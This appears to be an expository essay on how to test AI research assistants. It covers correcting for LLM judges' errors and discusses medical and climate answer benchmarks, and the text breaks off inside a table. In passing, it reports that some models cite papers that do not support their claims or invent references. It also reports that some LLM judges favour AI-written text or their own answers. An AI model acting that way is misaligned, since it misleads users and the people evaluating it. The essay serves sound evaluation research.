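A judge's sensitivity is the share of supported claims that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it fails. Suppose that a judge passes 98% of supported claims and 50% of unsupported ones. If 75% of a tool's claims are supported, the judge will report

0.98 × 75% + 0.50 × 25% = 86%

The tool appears 11 points better than it is. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

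true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48, or 75%. Rogan and Gladen introduced it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

Uncorrected scores also understate differences between tools. The same judge would give 91% to a tool whose true rate was 85%, so a real gap of 10 points would look like a gap of 5.

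To find the judge's error rates, people have to mark a sample of claims themselves, and a small sample gives a very uncertain correction. If the judge passes 10 of 20 unsupported claims, its specificity could be between about 30% and 70%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 57% to 82%. Estimating the corrected rate to within about 5 points would take roughly 360 human-marked claims, half of them unsupported. People could get the same precision without a judge by marking about 290 claims chosen at random, so a judge this poor would save no work.

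It is worth correcting for a judge's errors even when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. On 164 pairs of comments marked by humans, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The study then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs.

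The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores on these questions could give a confident result that the better model was worse.

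Goo and colleagues' results show the same problem with citations. They tested five judges on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had labelled. The last column applies those error rates to an invented tool with 75% of its claims supported:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score it would give the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 79% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% | 40% |
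| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 37% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 24% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 20% |

The five judges marked the same answers from real AI research assistants and rated between about 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported, so every judge passed at least 80% of them. DeBERTa-NLI passed only 25% of supported claims on SciFact, and it could not have passed 80% of the assistants' citations at that rate. Its error rates must have been very different on the assistants' answers, so developers should measure a judge's errors on output from the tool they are testing.

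### Combining a few human marks with many machine marks

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes another way to use a small human-marked sample to correct a large machine-marked one. In its simplest form,

estimate = judge's average on all answers − judge's average error on the human-marked sample

Suppose a judge passes 86% of 10,000 claims. People mark a random 300 of the 10,000 and pass 228, or 76%. The judge passed 261 of the same 300, or 87%, so its pass rate was 11 points too high. The estimate for the whole set is 86 − 11 = 75%. Its margin of error is about 4 points, compared with about 5 for the 300 human marks alone.

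*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is more precise than the 1978 formula when samples are large. Lee and colleagues found that the method can be biased if the human-marked answers differ from the rest, for example because they are easier. The 1978 formula still works then, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Choosing the human-marked answers at random from the full set avoids this bias.

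If the judge is very inaccurate, the simple method can be less precise than the human marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving such a judge less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when testers compare two systems, the share of human marking a judge saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and those from human marks. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%, and 0.9 saves about 81%.

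A tester can also use the judge only to choose which answers people should mark. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting by grouping answers with similar judge scores, having people mark the same share of each group, and averaging the human marks with each group weighted by its size. The judge can't bias the result, because the average contains only human marks. In the paper's main tests with ten groups, adding the best statistical correction of the kind studied reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, so a small team could start without the correction.

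### Judges can be too strict or too lenient

Leung and colleagues used their 1,248 decisions about relevance and support to test eight LLM judges. The citations came from one long report on 25 topics, in which the team had altered about 60% of the claims, mostly to introduce errors. Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, even for the subtlest types of error, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the sources supported. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, yet the differences in their overall scores on support could have been due to chance.

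If judges are this strict with ordinary reports, the support rates of 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for deep research agents are too low. However, the benchmark is unusual, and its labels may favour some judges because language models, including two of the eight judges tested, drafted them before a person reviewed each one.

By contrast, Hwang and colleagues found that an LLM judge was usually more lenient than experts marking the same claims. The judge and the experts agreed 75% of the time on citation precision and 69% on citation recall, rising to 81% and 75% when Elicit's reports were excluded. The judge's errors therefore seem to have differed between tools, which could distort a ranking even if its average bias was small. Since the two studies used different texts and instructions, they don't show whether another judge will be too lenient or too strict.

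Judges may also favour AI-written text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. On the Elo scale used in chess, an uncalibrated judge rated those reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The judge was moderately good at checking whether a review covered the expected papers but struggled to tell whether the claims had support.

*BenGER* (2026) tests whether an AI judge could replace a human reviewer of answers to German legal problems. With one expert's marks as the standard, GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written answers but failed on AI-written ones. A developer should therefore check the judge on AI-written answers, even if human-written answers with existing marks are easier to find.

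A judge can also change during a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found large differences in strictness between models that marked essays, and providers changed or withdrew models without notice. Testers can detect such changes by having the judge mark the same answers at regular intervals.

### When judges agree with each other

Some testers use a panel of judges and take their agreement as a sign that the marks are reliable. Han and Kim tested whether clearer rubrics would make such panels more accurate. An editing model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which five judges disagreed most. For summaries of news articles, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two markers. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and a set of dialogues, the rewriting did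 not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

Agreement between judges can be misleading, partly because judges share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a cheaper model that gives a probability for each permitted answer, on 5,003 decisions with human labels. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On the errors that Jev made with the most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

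Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, because the judges and human raters had different instructions for the graded scales. Whatever the cause, a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the panel makes. Jev could still save money, since it marked the whole set for about 6 cents and was often about as accurate as the LLM judges.

### The case for LLM judges

In some tests, LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared LLM judges with five experts on three aspects of scientific laws that models had proposed. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.84 between the judges and the experts' combined labels, and 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. The tasks had detailed criteria, which may have made agreement easier.

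Some other results in favour of judges are weaker than they look. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs of research reports, but random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that people called 97.5% of a judge's scores for deep research reports reasonable, but they could see the judge's scores and reasoning, and might have given different scores on their own.

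*IdeaScientist* (2026) compares judges with two experts who scored 50 research proposals. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the three best judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. But an average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores, so it is easier to match. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.63 with their average. By that standard, the three best judges did slightly worse than another expert would have, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

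LLM judges can also check every claim. If a fault affects 10 of 10,000 claims, people who mark a random 300 have a 74% chance of missing it. A judge that marks all 10,000 could flag several examples for people to examine, even if its overall score is biased.

### When experts disagree

Expert marks are not a perfect reference standard either. In Hwang and colleagues' study, pairs of experts gave the same verdict in only 55% of comparisons. This is partly because the study counted it as full disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Counting those cases as half agreement raises the figure to 83%. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest marks for the same legal answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average, similar to the gaps of several grades that earlier research found in German legal marking.

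Disagreement among experts limits the score that even a perfect tool can get. Suppose experts mark 90% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes. Two experts will agree 82% of the time, and a tool that is always right will score only 90% against one expert's marks. Using the majority verdict of three experts raises that limit to about 97%. A tester who needs to know whether a tool reaches 99% would need a more accurate standard.

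The LLM judge tested by Hwang and colleagues may have been a better substitute for a general researcher than for a specialist, though the samples were small. When experts marked each aspect of reports near their own field, their overall scores agreed with the judge's in 66.7% of 60 comparisons. Agreement was 58.7% across 75 comparisons when the experts wrote questions about subjects they knew intimately.

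Adding experts removes random mistakes, but it won't settle a question on which specialists disagree. Han and Kim used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that includes verdicts from several physicians. They treated the majority verdict as correct and left out ties. This gives a clear standard but excludes some of the cases that divide doctors most. A tester can keep those cases by reporting them separately, along with how many experts chose each verdict.

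## What would show that medical answers are right?

Medicine has better reference standards than most fields. Randomised trials compare a treatment with an alternative, systematic reviews combine the trials on a question, and guidelines turn the evidence into recommendations. A tester who asks whether vitamin D prevents falls can mark the answer against the latest good review. Advice about one patient is harder to mark because it also has to suit that patient, reflect current guidance and avoid omissions that could cause harm.

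### What a correct answer has to include

Even when a guideline exists, testers have to read it closely. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two AI answers about how often to do blood tests after weight-loss surgery. Both refer to guidance from the same American surgical society. One says to test every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and yearly after that. The other says every three to six months in the first year and yearly after that. They disagree about the second year, and a tester would have to check the society's current guideline to see which is right.

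Advice that suits one patient can be dangerous for another. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction. That might be reasonable after a mild reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist, and its answer was marked as having no errors.

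Suitability also depends on location. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had physicians mark whether answers to 507 cases from Kenya were accurate, safe and suited to the local context.

Testers can check suitability by changing the details of a case. Wu and colleagues made ten versions of each case with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on the altered versions. Testers could also change a detail that should matter, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, and see whether the advice changes.

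Omissions are easy to miss because every sentence in the answer may be true. An answer about a urinary infection might name the right antibiotic but fail to say which symptoms mean the patient should come back. A tester can catch this only by listing beforehand what the answer must contain. Where guidelines don't cover the case, specialists have to write the list, and small panels are common. Yang and Ko reviewed 71 studies of AI answers in health care and found that panels of human markers generally had five members or fewer (*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*).

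### Exam marks and open questions

Developers often report scores on multiple-choice exams because these are easy to mark. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 92.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. But when medical experts marked its free-text answers to 200 other questions, only 68.0% had no factual errors.

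The format explains only part of the gap. Half of the 200 questions came from a harder exam set, on which GPT-4o chose the right option only 71.1% of the time. The marking was also strict, because one false statement made the whole answer count as wrong. Answers averaged about 20 statements, so even a low error rate per statement could make many answers fail. An exam that marks only the chosen option would not detect such mistakes.

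Exam scores also no longer distinguish between the models. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested models on MedQA and on 657 difficult biomedical research questions. GLM-5 scored 89.9% on MedQA and solved 26.1% of the research questions, while Qwen3-235B, an older model, scored 90.7% on MedQA but solved only 3.5% of the research questions. A score of 90% on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle difficult questions, though a low score would still be a good reason to reject the model.

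Open-ended tests are closer to real use. HealthBench grades answers in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, uses real chats with clinicians. Wu and colleagues cite HealthBench Professional as part of their evidence that progress on knowledge tests hasn't consistently improved how models manage complex cases.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

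An AI research assistant is supposed to be more accurate than a chatbot because it looks things up. Kim and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the 200 questions with and without retrieval. The retrieval system searched PubMed, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks, and gave the model the 16 passages that seemed most relevant. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments about the passages, citations and answers. About 70% of these judgments matched passages to required facts or to citations, so the comparison between answers is based on far fewer than 80,502 judgments.

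Most of the problems began with the search. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The models then chose poorly among those passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%, while Llama's fell by one point from 39.5%.

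Irrelevant passages seem to have made the smaller model, Llama, less accurate. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. Retrieval may also have caused it to omit facts it could have supplied without help. Of the essential facts that none of the passages contained, Llama included 51.3% without retrieval and 44.8% with it.

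GPT-4o's drop is less certain, because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct. The 22% figure may be too low. A passage counted as relevant only if it supported an essential fact in the reference answer, so a passage that supported some other correct statement counted as irrelevant. This may partly explain why 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements that cited "irrelevant" passages were correct.

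Kim and colleagues improved the results by filtering out irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer to write a better search query. With both changes, Llama's accuracy on the MedMCQA exam set was up to 12 points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points there and nothing on the exams where it already did well. But these were multiple-choice tests, so they don't show that the changes would reduce errors in free-text answers.

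Systems in 2026 can search repeatedly instead of relying on one set of passages. Jeong tested agents on the 657 research questions with and without tools for searching ten biomedical databases. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with the tools and 60.8% without, while GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% with them and 30.8% without. Because the confidence intervals overlap, Jeong concludes that the tools gave no measurable advantage. That is too cautious for GPT-5.5, since intervals can overlap even when a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the two runs as independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Retrieval therefore probably helped GPT-5.5, the strongest model, a little, but there is no sign that it helped GLM-5.1.

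One reason may be that some agents don't use their tools when questions are hard. On a set of research priorities, GLM-5.1 gave 65% of its answers without searching, and DeepSeek-V4 gave 62%. A developer can easily count such answers from the logs.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

Medical citations from AI models now tend to lead to real papers, but those papers don't always support the claims. Jeong describes an agent that correctly reported a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy as about 91% but cited an eye study that never mentioned a vaccine. Of 4,863 citations from three models, only 0.7% had invented identifiers. An LLM judge then compared the real papers' titles and abstracts with the claims and rated 15.9% of the papers as not supporting them.

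The 15.9% comes from three open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it isn't a general error rate for medical AI. Jeong didn't check the citations of GPT-5.5 or the other leading agents. The rate ranged from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of the citations, to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, which supplied only 97. It also depends on the judge, and was 10.6% overall when Claude Opus 4.7 did the judging. The remaining citations weren't all sound either, as the first judge rated only 37.4% as fully supporting their claims. Medical experts haven't yet checked these verdicts, and in a small test, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judges did.

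An earlier method, SourceCheckup (2025), splits a medical answer into statements and uses a language model to judge whether the cited sources support each one. Doctors checked these verdicts. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

Agents that search the open web may also invent more references than agents connected to PubMed. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 review of these systems in medicine by Wong, Ong and colleagues, takes its main citation figures from a study in which Keplinger and colleagues asked five agents to write a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable and about 70% were completely correct, but more than half of its cited statements misrepresented the source, often subtly. For the agents from Google and Perplexity, 47% to 50% of references had fake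 authors or titles. These results cover one topic and older products, so they show which errors can occur but are weaker evidence of how often they occur now.

If a language model writes the reference answers, testers should check its sources. Jeong had one write reference answers for the benchmark, and nearly all of the citations led to real papers, but in a sample of roughly 360 citations, about 74% didn't support the claims. Jeong therefore used the answers only as background when drafting the marking criteria.

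### Marking questions without a settled answer

Doctors also ask questions that research hasn't answered, and a confident reply to one of these is wrong even if it later turns out to be true. *OpenBioRQ* contains 12,553 such questions. For each one, a language model writes a checklist of five to eight criteria before any marking begins, with weights from 1 to 3. A judge gives each criterion 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't:

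score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The answer must mention a particular protein as a target, state that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid calling any of them proven.

An answer counts as solving the question if it scores at least 0.5, which is risky for medical advice. Suppose the checklist also requires real evidence for the claims, and all four criteria have equal weight. An answer that names the protein and cites real evidence, but never mentions the lack of trials and calls a treatment proven, would score 0.5 and pass. A tester could prevent this by failing any answer that contains a dangerous mistake, whatever its total score.

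Fixed checklists raised the correlation between LLM judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. That makes results easier to repeat, but Jeong hasn't yet compared the scores with those of medical experts. LLM judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people, as Han and Kim found when they clarified rubrics.

### Two tests of OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and the company estimates that about 40% of physicians use it. Two tests published in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether it is better than general models. The first, by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* and updated their 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, with newer models. Feng and colleagues published the second later that month.

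| | Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026 version | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Doctors' questions | 100 from an institution's ChatGPT system | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians marking | 12 from one institution | 149 from 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
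| Favoured | General models | OpenEvidence |

Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. A panel of three AI models marked these answers. The benchmark answers may also have been in the general models' training data. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* thought the first version of the study had "fundamental flaws", and the researchers added the 100 doctors' questions in response to the reviews.

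Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. OpenEvidence alleged that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product and had been refused. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests properly.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the second test, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. When physicians compared answers for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence's answer 25 percentage points more often than the other answer, and GPT-5.5's 21 points less often. OpenEvidence also came out ahead among physicians who had no account with it.

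But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians contacted (1.2%) completed the survey. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, too little time to check many sources. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources, yet the physicians in the main analysis saw only the text of the answers, without citations. Longer answers also did better on accuracy, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

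The choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement between the tests. Feng and colleagues also used HealthBench questions, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 14 points. The marking method may matter more. When Feng and colleagues had three language models judge the same pairs, the models usually picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the rest differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. OpenEvidence may also have changed between the tests.

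A hospital can't learn from either result how often OpenEvidence is wrong. A physician can prefer the better of two bad answers, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether the errors would hurt anyone.

### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, measures that potential harm using 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. For each case, physicians reviewed a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three of them rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or more counts as a potentially harmful error, as does recommending one rated 3 or less. Errors at the ends of the scale count as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

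In tests, 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which checking an answer's citations would not reveal. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, which supports OpenEvidence's general argument for specialised tools. This doesn't show that searching was the reason, because the companies had also tuned their products for medical advice.

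To see why severity matters, consider three invented tools that each give 100 answers and get 90 right. NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, so

expected harm per 100 answers = mild errors + 8 × moderate errors + 24 × severe errors

| Invented tool | Accuracy | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Expected harm | Expected harm if severe errors weigh 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
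| A | 90% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 90% | 8 | 0 | 2 | 56 | 208 |
| C | 90% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Tools A and B are equally accurate and differ in only two answers, but B's expected harm is more than twice as high. B looks safer than C with NOHARM's weights, but much more dangerous if a severe error counts 100 times as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because they gave stable rankings, not because they had measured that a severe error does 24 times the harm. A hospital should therefore look at the number of errors at each severity level and decide how much worse a severe one is.

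The benchmark's error rates don't predict how many patients a tool would injure. A doctor might catch a mistake, and the automatic marker often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. But requiring three physicians to agree probably excluded some severe errors. The marker still seems sound, because it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78).

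Severe errors are also rare, so estimating their rate requires a large sample. The ten altered versions of each case bring NOHARM to 1,100 tasks, but results for versions of the same case had correlations of 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula for clustered data, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases. With 150 independent cases, an observed rate of 2.9% would be consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 7%. Showing that a tool makes severe errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 independent cases with no severe errors.

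Having physicians mark that many answers is expensive. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a panel of language models to score harm. Testers would need to check the panel carefully against specialists, because the combined rankings of Feng and colleagues' three LLM judges had almost no correlation with the physicians' rankings. Testers should also report harm separately for different kinds of case. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 did well on most of the emergencies but got the worst possible score on one harm-reduction scenario where the other five models scored 1 or 2.

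### Right answers and healthier patients

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to say that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior authors, sees OpenEvidence as reference material and doesn't think anyone expects reference material to affect outcomes by itself. The evidence a hospital needs depends on how it uses the tool. If doctors consult it but make their own decisions, having specialists blindly mark its answers to the hospital's own questions could be enough to justify using it. If the hospital acts on the tool's recommendations without reviewing each one, it would also need a trial that follows patients.

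## What would show that climate answers are right?

Nobody can rerun the climate with lower emissions or check a projection for 2100 today, so testers have to compare many climate answers with experts' assessments of the evidence. The most authoritative assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose authors review the published research every several years.

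### The IPCC's reports as a reference standard

The IPCC's *Technical Summary* from its fifth assessment describes certainty in two separate ways. Confidence is a judgment in words, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. An answer that turns "medium confidence" into "a 50% chance" has confused the two.

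The labels are useful but imprecise. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules for using them in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the rules stayed the same despite criticism that authors had applied them inconsistently. An answer that uses "high" where the IPCC uses "medium" may therefore be defensible, but one that reports a consensus where the IPCC has low confidence is much harder to defend.

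The reports also go out of date. The physical science volume of the sixth assessment appeared in 2021, and experts were reviewing the first draft of its successor between August and October 2026, according to the IPCC (2026). An answer that contradicts the 2021 volume may be wrong, or it may rest on better research published since. Testers need specialists who know the newer literature to decide which is the case. They also need local records for questions about places that the reports don't cover in detail.

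### The right number with the wrong conditions

Take an invented example. An assessment projects, with medium confidence, that the wettest day of the year in western Norway will bring 20% more rain in 2081–2100 than in 1995–2014 if emissions are very high. An engineer designing storm drains asks an AI research assistant about this. Each of these answers has the right number and one mistake:

| Part of the answer | What the assistant writes | What the assessment supports |
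|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 20% more if countries cut emissions quickly | 20% more with very high emissions |
| Period | 20% more by 2050 | 20% more in 2081–2100 |
| Region | 20% more in Oslo | 20% more in western Norway |
| Confidence | Scientists are certain of a 20% increase | Medium confidence |

A tester who checks only the number would pass all four answers. A rubric with one point each for the number, scenario, period, region and confidence would give every answer 80%, even though any of them could lead to a drain of the wrong size. For this kind of work, it makes more sense to pass an answer only if all five are right.

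### Can a model predict the IPCC's confidence?

Testers can score confidence judgments automatically because IPCC authors often print a confidence label at the end of a sentence. *ClimateX* (2023) introduced a set of 8,094 such sentences from the sixth assessment. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 of them and asked models to choose from low, medium, high and very high.

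Without search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 48.7% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, and three educated people without climate expertise scored 36.2%. With search, Gemini scored 89.3%.

The improvement with search may show only that Gemini can look up a sentence. The test sentences came from public reports that print the answer next to each one, so the model could have found the original sentence and copied its label. Lacombe and colleagues didn't control for this. A better test would block the IPCC's own pages, or use statements from the next assessment and only the research that its authors had.

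Even the scores without search may overstate what models know about the evidence, because the wording gives clues. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely", and the program scored 40.7%. A small language model trained on the other sentences scored 53.7%, more than any of the large models without search.

The researchers also measured overconfidence by scoring the confidence labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and averaging the model's score minus the IPCC's. Without search, Gemini chose the wrong label about half the time, but its average was only +0.07 because its overstatements and understatements nearly cancelled out. Testers should count overstatements and understatements separately, since overstated confidence may do more harm. They should also check the confidence expressed in full answers, because labelling someone else's sentence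 is a different task.

### CLINB: real questions and invented references

*CLINB* (Chen Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested full answers to real questions from the logs of chatclimate.ai, a climate chatbot. It included about 30 questions on each of six topics, from extreme weather to climate finance. Authoritative sources could settle about 36% of the questions, another 35% needed technical expertise, and researchers still debated the remaining 29%.

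Forty "Experts", mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, and 17 "Advocates", who ran public workshops on the IPCC's findings, edited drafts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then compared answers in pairs, recording 8,654 preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these preferences to draft a rubric for each question, and six senior academics, the "Scientists", corrected the rubrics. Some draft rubrics had missed important details, such as scenarios in which warming passes a target and later falls back below it.

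The team then tested six models against the best human-edited answer to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the pairs using the rubrics and the results of a link check. It ranked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 well above the human-edited answers, and the team described the leading models' knowledge as PhD-level. The Experts also rated the four models they assessed above the human-edited answers for knowledge. However, the human editors had started from a weaker model's drafts, so the comparison doesn't show what they could have written with a stronger one.

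The models' references were much less reliable than their knowledge. The models invented 10% to 25% of their references, and o3 had the highest rate. When the team made images compulsory, the models invented 50% to 80% of the image links. They were required to give a web address for every piece of evidence but couldn't search, so they had to produce addresses from memory. These rates therefore don't apply to assistants that search, which can copy an address from a page they have found.

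The results also show how much a single score depends on the treatment of references. The team told the judge to ignore facts with invalid references. When they removed this penalty, o3 rose from third place to first, and its Elo score rose from 1,019 to 1,321. The rubrics had the opposite problem, because the judge often gave credit for correct facts that had no source. Separate scores for knowledge and references would avoid both problems.

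### Why did the Experts and the Scientists disagree about GPT-5?

The Experts compared answers from the top five systems in 1,976 contests. The Scientists then repeated 72 contests in which the Experts and the LLM judge had disagreed:

| System | LLM judge | Experts | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,150 | 906 | 1,040 ± 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,135 | 1,115 | 1,149 ± 111 |
| o3 | 1,018 | 950 | 959 ± 114 |
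| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1,015 | 943 ± 144 |
| Human-edited answers | 945 | 1,015 | 910 ± 115 |

The Experts ranked GPT-5 last, while the Scientists ranked it second. Chen Huebscher and colleagues attribute this mainly to familiarity bias. The Experts had spent the earlier stages reading Gemini's answers and may have grown used to its style. GPT-5's answers were terser and used more mathematical notation.

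Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the Experts had seen no more of Claude than of GPT-5 and still ranked Claude first, 100 points above Gemini. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

The Experts' scores for separate qualities suggest another explanation. They rated GPT-5 third of five for knowledge but last for presentation and last for images, which it didn't provide. The team says the Scientists cared less about images. The Experts also lacked time to check every technical detail, so they may have relied more on what was easy to see. Familiarity could still have contributed, since Gemini did better with the Experts than with the Scientists.

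The Scientists' ranking may not be right either. Their intervals are so wide that GPT-5's second place could be chance, and they saw only contests picked for disagreement. They had also corrected the rubrics that the judge used, so their agreement with the judge isn't independent confirmation. New experts who had never worked with Gemini could test the familiarity explanation by comparing the same answers twice, first as written and then without images and in a uniform style.

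### Local temperatures from memory

Users also ask about particular places, where weather records give a firmer reference standard. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models for the average July temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land. The models couldn't look anything up. The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and compared them with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model. They summarised the errors as

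root-mean-square error = √(average of (model's temperature − ERA5 temperature)²)

which gives large errors extra weight. Most models had an error of 3 to 6 °C. GPT-5 had the lowest, at 3.5 °C, and a model specialised in climate, ClimateGPT 70B, had the highest, at 10.2 °C.

Errors were largest in high mountains, as GPT-5's results show:

| Altitude | Share of points | GPT-5's error | Average bias |
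|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 m | 60.5% | 1.9 °C | 0.1 °C too cold |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.1 °C | 1.5 °C too warm |
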